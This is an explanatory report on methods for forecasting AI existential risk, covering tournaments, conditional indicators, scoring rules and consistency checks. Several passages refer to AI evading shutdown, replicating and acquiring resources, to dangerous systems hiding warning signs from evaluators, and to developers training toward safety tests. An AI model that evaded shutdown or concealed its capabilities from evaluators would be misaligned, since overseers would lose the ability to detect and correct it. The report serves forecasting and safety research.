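In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Experts and superforecasters had ended an earlier tournament on existential risk with very different views on AI. The organizers recruited 11 "skeptics" (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 "concerned" participants (AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with knowledge of AI). Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

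The skeptics and the concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible indicators. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. The table gives median answers to some of the most informative questions.

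| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| A panel accepts a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
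| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1.00% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1.00% |
| Top superforecasters expect technology capable of causing extinction to exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |

(Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Each figure is a separate median, so a row need not describe any one person's views.)

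Each side's best indicator was a change of mind among people it already trusted. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't change their estimates at all if those researchers halved theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared. It is still a weak indicator, because superforecasters in 2030 will be answering the same unresolvable question about 2100. A higher estimate from them wouldn't show that they were right to change their minds.

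The other indicators differed because the two sides were unsure about different things. Many skeptics doubted that AI could kill everyone and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. They wanted to see lethal technology or actual misbehavior. The concerned participants already found the theory persuasive but were unsure whether anybody would learn to control such systems.

The two sides also disagreed about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Any event before 2030 would probably do little to settle this disagreement.

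The METR question was expected to narrow the disagreement most, and it was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a skeptic, "Blake", who put the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant, "Yael", who put it at 22.9%. Yael would go up to 30.5% after such a finding and down to 19.4% without one, while Blake would stay near 0.2% either way, so only the absence of the finding would bring them closer. The researchers weight the two cases by a compromise between Blake's and Yael's probabilities for the finding (15% and 31.5%) and expect the gap to shrink by about 5%, or roughly one percentage point.

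The expected gap narrows because Yael and Blake disagree about how likely the finding is. Using Yael's probability of 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because nobody can expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction without being inconsistent. Using Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9 points, because Blake expects Yael to be reassured.

Two questions on popular topics had no value for the median person in either group: whether US economic growth would average at least 4% through 2030, and whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release.

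### Where the indicators stand in late 2026

Most of these questions have until 2030 to resolve, but AI has already met the condition of one of the 33 shorter-term ones. It asked whether an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both the Hilbert and Millennium lists, in November 2026. A panel still has to rule that the key steps came from AI before the question formally resolves.

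In 2023, the median skeptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 10%, so the skeptics came closer. Neither group thought it would change their estimate of the risk much. The concerned group's median estimate was 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't, while the skeptics' was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. One of the most dramatic events on the list therefore leaves the disagreement almost unchanged, unless participants react differently from how they said they would.

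Another question was whether an AI system would beat a team of ten superforecasters on 100 questions. The answer looks close to "yes". In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. This question also had little value for either side.

The METR question matters more and still seems to be open. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It probably would not have given that reason if it had found the models able to replicate and evade shutdown in the wild.

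### Scoring against a good estimate

Organizers can also pay forecasters before the outcome is known by using an estimate in its place. Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed proxy scoring rules for this in 2017. The quadratic version works like reciprocal scoring, with the estimate in place of the other team's median. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting honestly if they think the estimate is unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average given everything they know. Forecasters who have evidence that the estimate doesn't reflect will not think it is unbiased.

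A good estimate also removes some of the luck in ordinary scoring. Suppose an event has a 5% chance, and one person says 5% while another says 20%. If the organizer scores them on the outcome, the second person wins whenever the event happens, one time in twenty. If the organizer scores them against an estimate instead, the first person is certain to win when the estimate is 6% and certain to lose when it is 15%. For AI risk, the choice of estimate could decide who wins. The skeptics put the risk at 0.12% and the concerned group at 20%, and whichever figure the organizer uses as the estimate, a forecaster who gives the other one loses 0.04 points.

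Indicators could tie such an estimate to real events. In the first example, an organizer could announce that in 2030 the estimate will be 12% if the testing group reports the finding and 3.25% if it doesn't. A forecaster who accepts those numbers and gives the finding a 20% chance expects an estimate of 5%, and should report that. Another forecaster agrees on everything else but thinks the finding would mean a 40% risk. Their honest forecast is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 3.25% = 10.6%, but reporting 5% still gives them the best expected score, because the organizer scores only the indicator and assumes its link to the catastrophe.

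### The part that nobody scores

In 2030, the organizer can check the 20% but not the 12% or the 40%, which, like the original question, cannot be resolved. The collaboration gives some reason to distrust such numbers. Its organizers asked participants to estimate the risk if two AI disasters occurred, the second worse than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median was 37%. When the organizers asked again and allowed about an hour, it was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. One participant said 90% and another 6%.

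A disaster could reasonably raise or lower estimates of the risk from AI. It would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the conditional-trees study made the same point and asked why the study's experts were so confident that a warning would mean more risk.

People may also fail to update as they say they will. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates. Yet three of the six who lowered their estimates during the project cited how governments and the public were starting to respond to AI. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether forecasters revise their views as they predicted, which would show whether they are consistent but not whether their revisions are right.

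Most participants also seem to have given conditional rather than interventional probabilities. That is the right choice for an indicator, but it means policymakers can't read the forecasts about new AI regulation as estimates of the regulation's effect.

One skeptic argued that a "yes" on the METR question might mean little, because the AI might barely have the three abilities and need not have harmed anyone, and because the finding would probably lead people to strengthen their defenses. Forecasters who expect dangerous AI may imagine an alarming "yes" while skeptics imagine a technicality, so their conditional forecasts can differ even if they would react the same way to the same event.

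A "no" can also mislead, which is a bigger problem for this question because most of the expected agreement comes from a "no". The reader who asked about warnings also noted an argument that the most dangerous systems would be good at not giving any. METR said in its October 2026 review that it was not confident its methods would detect a higher risk.

**Few people set the weights.** With 11 people in each group, Rosenberg and colleagues checked how stable their rankings were by repeatedly drawing 11 people at random from the same group, allowing repeats. The concerned group's top indicators stayed near the top, but the skeptics' ranking was mostly noise below the first few. McCaslin and colleagues averaged their eight superforecasters' ratings instead of taking the median, reasoning that an outlier in a small sample may represent a real faction. Averaging is reasonable for finding questions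 worth asking, but riskier if the same ratings determine what people earn.

**Training toward the indicator.** The conditional forecasts describe how an indicator relates to risk when nobody is trying to influence the indicator. If a regulator or an investor starts to rely on it, developers have a reason to produce the result directly. One question in the collaboration asked whether researchers would build a capable language model that never describes violence, whatever the input, and could show this by testing and robust theoretical reasoning. The concerned group's median risk was 8% if they did. Several participants said the theoretical reasoning was what reassured them, because it would show that researchers understood how such models work. But a developer could get much of the visible behavior by training on examples and filtering the output, without understanding the models any better.

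The experts' favorite question in the conditional-trees study has a similar weakness, because it counts good scores on alignment tests as a sign of safety. Testers can keep some tests secret and replace them often, but then the indicator in 2030 may differ from the one forecasters had in mind when they gave their conditional probabilities. Indicators based on deaths or economic damage are harder to game, but they resolve only after the harm has happened.

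## Do a track record and consistent answers show whom to trust?

A sponsor who can't check a forecast for 2100 can still check how accurate the forecaster's resolved forecasts were and whether their answers to related questions contradict one another.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about threats to humanity, some about the year 2100 and others due to resolve within a few years. The experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. If the most accurate short-run forecasters had mostly held one view, that would have been a reason to lean toward it.

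### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and wasn't statistically significant.

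Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each had given to the result that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
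| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts also overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, so a tournament with more AI questions might have ranked them first.

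Each of the four AI results was two to four times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but that assumes the results were independent. All four depended on how fast AI improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Evidence about the speed of AI progress also doesn't show whether fast progress would end in catastrophe.

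A sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the scores could reflect large differences in skill. Yet individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and slow-moving quantities that stayed on trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

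### What a correlation near zero can show

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on these questions with their beliefs about long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. A sponsor therefore can't use this tournament to argue that more accurate forecasters expect either more or less danger.

Short-run skill could still help with long-run questions. The correlation is between skill and what people believe about the long run, and nobody knows yet whose beliefs are accurate. If the true risk is in the middle of the participants' range, and skilled forecasters cluster around it while the others scatter in both directions, skill would help a lot but the correlation would still be zero.

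Thirty-eight questions are also too few to measure skill well. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) considers 100 events that each have a 50% chance of happening. A contestant who is always 10 points off, saying 40% or 60% at random, beats a perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. With 38 events, this rises to about 31%.

Aldous also simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The most likely winner was around the 100th best contestant. The very best contestants never won, because they all made nearly the same forecasts, while some of the many less accurate contestants happened to err in the direction of what occurred. The effect is weaker if even the best contestants' forecasts are far from the true probabilities. The simulation assumes that contestants err independently, which is unrealistic when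 they all read the same news. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) suggest that reliable scores may take 100 or more questions.

Noisy scores make real correlations look smaller. If the true correlation between lasting skill and a belief about risk is 0.3, but lasting skill explains only a fifth of the variation in scores, the expected correlation between scores and the belief is 0.3 × √0.2, or about 0.13. Even with all 169 participants, a study would find no statistically significant correlation more often than not.

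The evidence is even weaker for AI risk, because the 38 questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The AI questions were about progress, not about whether people could control the resulting systems, so someone could have forecast every benchmark correctly and still be badly wrong about the danger.

Looking only at forecasters with outstanding records elsewhere doesn't show whom to trust either. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader named three such forecasters or groups whose estimates of AI risk were higher than the average superforecaster's, but admitted that the sample was tiny and confounded by the forecasters' communities.

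The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The 2030 results will let the institute test whether people who were accurate over two or three years are also accurate over eight. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends more frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, but treats how to infer long-range accuracy from such records as an open problem.

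### Does skill last as the horizon lengthens?

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Participants predicted which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change.

On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other participants. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Error grew with the horizon on both topics, but about 2.5 times as fast on borders, where the specialists had no advantage.

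This suggests that expertise can remain useful for 25 years when the subject changes slowly. The researchers compared specialists with other people, rather than each person's early scores with their later ones, so this isn't a direct test of track records. The samples were small (13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997), and participants spent only about a minute on each country. Every "yes" on nuclear status came from India, Pakistan or North Korea, so a few lucky judgments could account for much of the specialists' lead.

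Language models also forecast less accurately the further ahead they predict. In the Freeciv games that Lee and colleagues used, the nine models' average Brier score rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The ranking of forecasters can also change with how far ahead they predict, as it did for forecasts of quantities in the same games.

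In 1997, Tetlock also asked how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table shows each group's average answers and what its 10-year answer would imply for the longer periods if the risk stayed constant. The implied figures come from the formula 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ, where *f* is the risk per decade and *T* is the number of decades.

| Years ahead | Specialists | If their risk were constant | Others | If their risk were constant |
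|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat in the 25 years to 2022, so the specialists have the better record so far. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that this record doesn't help with the rest of the century, because the two groups gave almost the same answers for 50 and 100 years. The specialists' averages now imply slightly more risk ahead than the others' do. The specialists gave 11% for the first 25 years and 40% for all 100, so their implied risk for the remaining 75 is (40 − 11) / (100 − 11), or about 33%. The same calculation gives 29% for the others.

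A nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed their records, giving the specialists an average Brier score of 0.85 on the 10- and 25-year questions and the others 0.73. A good record of forecasting rare disasters may therefore mostly reflect the fact that the disasters haven't happened yet.

### Answers that have to fit together

Consistency checks don't need outcomes. In the table above, for example, cumulative risk must not fall as the period gets longer, and both groups' answers meet that condition. The non-specialists' answers would contradict each other only if we also assumed that risk is constant over time. They may have expected the world to become safer, or they may have failed to raise their first estimate enough.

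Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters who combined risks over time more coherently were also more accurate, but the evidence for this is weak. Most people's longer-range forecasts were lower than the compounding formula implied. Specialists' forecasts on nuclear weapons seemed to come closest to the formula, but across the two topics, specialists didn't fit it significantly better than other people did.

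The arithmetic behind the indicator forecasts in the previous section gives a stricter rule:

P(Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) + P(Y|not X)P(not X).

Suppose a forecaster gives the licensing law a 70% chance of passing, and puts the chance of a serious incident at 30% if it passes and 20% if it fails. The overall chance of an incident must then be 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 27%. If the forecaster says 40%, at least one of the four numbers has to change, though we can't tell which from the arithmetic alone.

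These are all forecasts about what will happen by itself. They also limit what the forecaster can say about imposing the law, P(Y|do X). In the 70% of cases where the law would have passed anyway, imposing it changes nothing, so an incident follows in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all cases. In the other 30%, the legislature would have rejected the law, and nobody will observe what happens if somebody imposes it there. At one extreme, no incident follows in any of these cases, and at the other, an incident follows in all of them. Therefore

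P(X and Y) ≤ P(Y|do X) ≤ P(X and Y) + P(not X),

which in this case is between 21% and 51%. Someone who gives these forecasts but says that imposing the law would reduce the risk to 10% has made a mistake. This assumes that an imposed law works just like one that passes normally. If imposing it meant an emergency decree that developers ignored, the bounds wouldn't apply.

The width of the range equals the probability that the law fails, so the check loses its force as the condition becomes unlikely:

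| Chance that the law passes | Lowest consistent P(Y\|do X) | Highest consistent P(Y\|do X) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% | 37% |
| 70% | 21% | 51% |
| 50% | 15% | 65% |
| 10% | 3% | 93% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% |

(The chance of an incident if the law passes by itself is 30% throughout.)

The last row shows the situation after the legislature has rejected the law, when any answer is consistent. For decisions still to come, the exercise may be most useful for isolating the judgment nobody can check. A forecaster who says 36% in the 70% case must believe that if somebody imposed a law that would otherwise have failed, an incident would follow half the time, since 0.21 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.36. An organizer can ask for that 50% estimate directly, along with the reasons for it.

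The bounds can't show whether the law helps. By the same reasoning, the risk if somebody blocked the law must lie between 6% and 76%, so the law could lower the risk by up to 55 percentage points or raise it by up to 45. This range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, whatever the forecaster believes about the observable events. Calling the law helpful or harmful therefore never contradicts those beliefs on its own.

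### Checking language models

Consistency checks suit language models because an organizer can ask a model thousands of related questions separately, without the model remembering its earlier answers. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasts from eight models against ten consistency rules. They measured each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. They correlated the models' inconsistency with their Brier scores on resolved questions, some taken from forecasting platforms and others generated from news articles. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

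| Rule | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B\|A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Total probability, as in the licensing example | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure of inconsistency gave a higher combined correlation (0.85 and 0.66). With that measure, the correlation for the total-probability rule alone was 0.77 on platform questions but only 0.06 on news questions, so that rule is a poor guide by itself.

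One reason may be that a model can easily satisfy some rules without knowing anything. A model that answers 50% to everything satisfies the total-probability rule and the rule about opposites. It fails the rule in the first row, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

Paleka and colleagues tested a limited set of models and excluded those that did worse than always answering 50%. Better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions. Consistency seems to add some information beyond the exam scores, but these results don't show that it could identify the best of several similar forecasters.

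Even OpenAI's o1-mini, a model built for reasoning, gave clearly inconsistent answers to 58% of the pairs of opposite questions from forecasting platforms. An inconsistency counted as clear if it was at least about as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so that people can compare models before the outcomes are known.

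Making a model more consistent is different from using consistency to judge it. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one type of contradiction, that type became rarer, but other types didn't reliably become rarer and accuracy didn't reliably improve.

Later work was more successful. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, 2026) started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the news. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its opposite and versions with higher or lower thresholds. They then trained a smaller model to revise each group of forecasts together after reading them and the reasoning behind them. This reduced the Brier score by 9.3% and the measured inconsistencies by 82–90%.

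| Method | Change in Brier score | Contradictions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | Most |
| Average of ten separate runs | −6.6% | About half |
| Moving the numbers to a nearby consistent set | −2.8% | All |
| Language model without the special training | +4.0% | All |

The last method produced perfectly consistent forecasts that were less accurate than the contradictory ones it started with. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their trained model, its gain dropped to 2.7%. So most of the improvement seems to have come from reconsidering the evidence, and contradictions were useful mainly as a sign that this was needed.

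The training also relied on questions with known outcomes. A sponsor could apply the trained model to forecasts on unresolvable questions, but would have to assume that it corrects them as well as it corrected forecasts that resolved within months. None of these checks involved interventions. Lee and colleagues propose asking models about the same Freeciv outcome under several conditions to see whether the answers are consistent, but leave this to future work.

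### When the format changes the answer

A forecaster should give the same probability however the organizer asks for it, but people often don't when the probability is very small. As part of the tournament project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about the risk of extinction. Some answered in percentages and others in odds such as "1 in 1,000". The estimates in odds were about six orders of magnitude lower, which is the difference between 1% and 1 in 100 million.

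In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee wrote that the size of the format's effect had surprised the team. The employee added that the effect was probably smaller for experts and superforecasters, because experts had mostly formed a view beforehand and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that if changing the format lowered superforecasters' estimates by only three orders of magnitude, it would still transform the debate about AI risk.

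The format may not be the only cause. Another reader suspected that the examples of very unlikely events in the odds version had lowered the answers, and suggested repeating the experiment with comparable examples in both versions.

A coarse scale can also distort answers. In Tetlock's 1988 and 1997 surveys, people could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points and were told to round down to zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. Someone who believed a risk was 4% gave the same answer as someone who believed it was 1 in a million.

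Ordinary scoring does little to correct such errors. If an event has a 1% chance, a person who says "1 in a million" has an expected Brier loss only 0.0001 higher than a person who says 1%. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes because it heavily penalizes people who gave a tiny probability to an event that happened, though no score can penalize anyone after extinction.

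An organizer can at least ask the same people in both formats and show them any mismatch. But if someone answers 1% in one format and 1 in 100 million in the other, the organizer can't tell from the mismatch which number is closer to the truth, or whether either is close. Ezra Karger says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

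### Consistent and wrong

A person's forecasts can be consistent with one another and still be inaccurate. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% could both answer every related question without contradicting themselves.

A track record may not help on counterfactual questions. Suppose two forecasters both give the licensing law a 70% chance of passing. Both also put the chance of an incident at 30% if it passes and 20% if it fails. They disagree only about what the law would do if it were imposed in the cases where the legislature would reject it. One thinks it would cut the risk in those cases from 20% to 10%, and the other thinks it would lead developers to work in secret and raise the risk to 40%. Their answers for P(Y|do X) are therefore 24% and 33%, both within the bounds. If they also agree about everything else that anyone will observe,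 they will always earn identical scores, although at least one of them is wrong about what the law would do.

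## How have these methods been used to forecast AI risk?

The tournament whose first 38 answers appear in the previous section was mainly about questions that nobody can score yet. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialized in AI. The other experts worked on nuclear weapons, biology, climate change or long-run risks in general. Everyone estimated the chance of a catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dying within five years) and of extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) from various causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also answered at least a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions.

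### Four stages and two kinds of payment

Ezra Karger described the four-stage design to 80,000 Hours. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage, the organizers merged teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team saw what other teams had said. Participants explained their forecasts in writing throughout, and won cash prizes if their teammates voted their comments the most useful.

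For the short-run questions, the organizers set money aside to pay people in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. For the long-run questions, they used a form of reciprocal scoring. Each person stated their own belief and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would each say, but only the two predictions earned money.

A post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute lists these incentives as an advantage over ordinary expert surveys, but the published estimates of AI risk come mainly from the question about people's own beliefs, which paid nothing. Someone who expects the others to be wrong can say so in the unpaid answer without losing money, so the pressure to conform falls on their predictions of others' answers instead. But the estimates then depend on participants' willingness to answer carefully and honestly without pay, plus whatever research they did to predict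 one another.

### The estimates

The table gives median forecasts of AI risk. The last two rows cover the fifth of each group who best predicted other people's answers.

| Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (about 30) | 12% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
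| Superforecasters who best predicted others (16) | 1.82% | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| AI experts who best predicted others (5) | 3% | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts thought AI more likely to cause extinction by 2100 than any other single source. The superforecasters nevertheless considered nuclear weapons about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. Both groups put the probability of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Karger takes this as a sign that the experts weren't simply more pessimistic about everything. Natural disasters, unlike AI, also have a long record from which anyone can calculate a rate.

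The groups were fairly close on how quickly AI would advance. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. They differed much more about the consequences. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2–3%.

The tournament didn't include a question on how likely extinction would be if advanced AI arrived by a given date, but a survey afterwards did. Among superforecasters who took the survey, the median risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.225% overall and 1% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. Someone who gave both answers could put the chance of AGI by 2070 at no more than 22.5%, because 1% of anything larger would exceed the overall risk. Yet the superforecasters expected advanced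 AI by 2060. The mismatch could be because the survey used a more demanding definition, under which cheap AI can fully replace human labor or transforms the economy to a similar degree. The medians may also come from different people. The organizers could have checked by asking each person the questions together and pointing out any conflict.

### Four months of argument

At the start, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. Karger doesn't put much weight even on this change. It was statistically significant, but the test treated the forecasts as independent, although the forecasters had been talking to one another for months. News about AI may also have changed people's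 forecasts more than the arguments did. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the change might have been different if everybody had stayed.

In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues argue that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when no result could embarrass them. This could explain why people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. A more charitable explanation is that someone who expects slow growth in AI's abilities and someone who expects an explosion may predict much the same for the next two years, because the two curves look alike at the beginning. Karger made this point in the interview, before most of the short-run questions had resolved.

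Karger read the discussions as they happened and found some excellent, but others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. In hindsight, Karger would have asked fewer questions and had someone guide the arguments. The institute's later project, which involved 22 people and covered only AI, did both, but the two sides still barely changed their views.

The results also depend on who took part. The organizers accepted experts who applied, instead of sampling from a defined population. Of these experts, 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But selection may also have narrowed the gap between the two groups' forecasts. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't join because they thought the risks negligible, and the most worried experts may have been too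 busy working on the problem to take part.

The Unjournal, which publishes independent evaluations of research, released one evaluation of the tournament's report in July 2024 and another in August. The evaluators wanted more statistical measures and inference. These would be useful partly because the report's confidence intervals describe how much a group's median might change with a different sample of similar people. A narrow interval around 0.38% therefore doesn't mean that the risk is close to 0.38%, or that any forecaster was sure of it.

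### Insight or conformity?

Among both superforecasters and experts, the people who best predicted others' answers gave the lowest estimates of extinction risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, while the bottom fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that good predictors plausibly understand their opponents' arguments best, which would be a reason to give their low estimates extra weight.

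A more mundane explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Suppose a group's true median is 1%, and everybody guesses a number halfway between that median and their own estimate. Someone who believes 0.1% guesses 0.55% and misses by 0.45 percentage points, while someone who believes 20% guesses 10.5% and misses by 9.5 points. The more worried forecaster gets a much worse score for predicting others, and would get the same score even if the true risk were 20%. Karger and colleagues did find that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts.

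Superforecasters may also owe some of their advantage to knowing one another, since they form a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years. Hadshar notes that they did better than experts overall only because they were better at predicting superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts.

The tournament's resolved questions give a little evidence against the insight reading. If predicting one's peers reflected a general forecasting skill, and that skill led people to low risk estimates, then accuracy on the short-run questions should also correlate with low estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute found no such correlation, although the scores are noisy enough to hide a modest one. A sponsor who relied on the AI experts who best predicted their peers would cut the estimated risk of extinction from 3%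 to 0.24% based on five people's forecasts. That seems to give far too much weight to a measure that nobody has validated over long horizons.

### A capability that arrived early

In the Forecasting Research Institute's next large study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again under a series of assumptions about what language models could do and which safeguards were in place.

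The median expert's baseline forecast was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% assuming that a model had matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Superforecasters answered similarly. These two forecasts are consistent only if the capability has at most a 20% chance (0.3 / 1.5) of arriving in time.

Most participants thought AI would not match the top team on the test until after 2030. But when the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model matched that team. The experts had badly underestimated the pace of AI, as had forecasters in the 2022 tournament.

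The early result shows only that the condition came true, not that the risk is now 1.5% or that it was ever right to multiply by five. Someone who pictured the capability arriving in the 2030s, after years of broader progress, could reasonably think that the same test score in 2025 meant less. A model may also do well on a written test without helping a novice much in the lab.

The randomized trial by Active Site, described earlier, bears on that second possibility, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to forecast its result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the result more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After learning that the models gave novices little measurable help, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an epidemic in 2028. They associated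 a fivefold benefit in a future trial with a doubling of the risk, a smaller change than the fivefold increase that experts in the first study had associated with a test score. The forecasts also became noticeably more alike, but participants saw one another's estimates along with the trial's result, so either could have caused the agreement.

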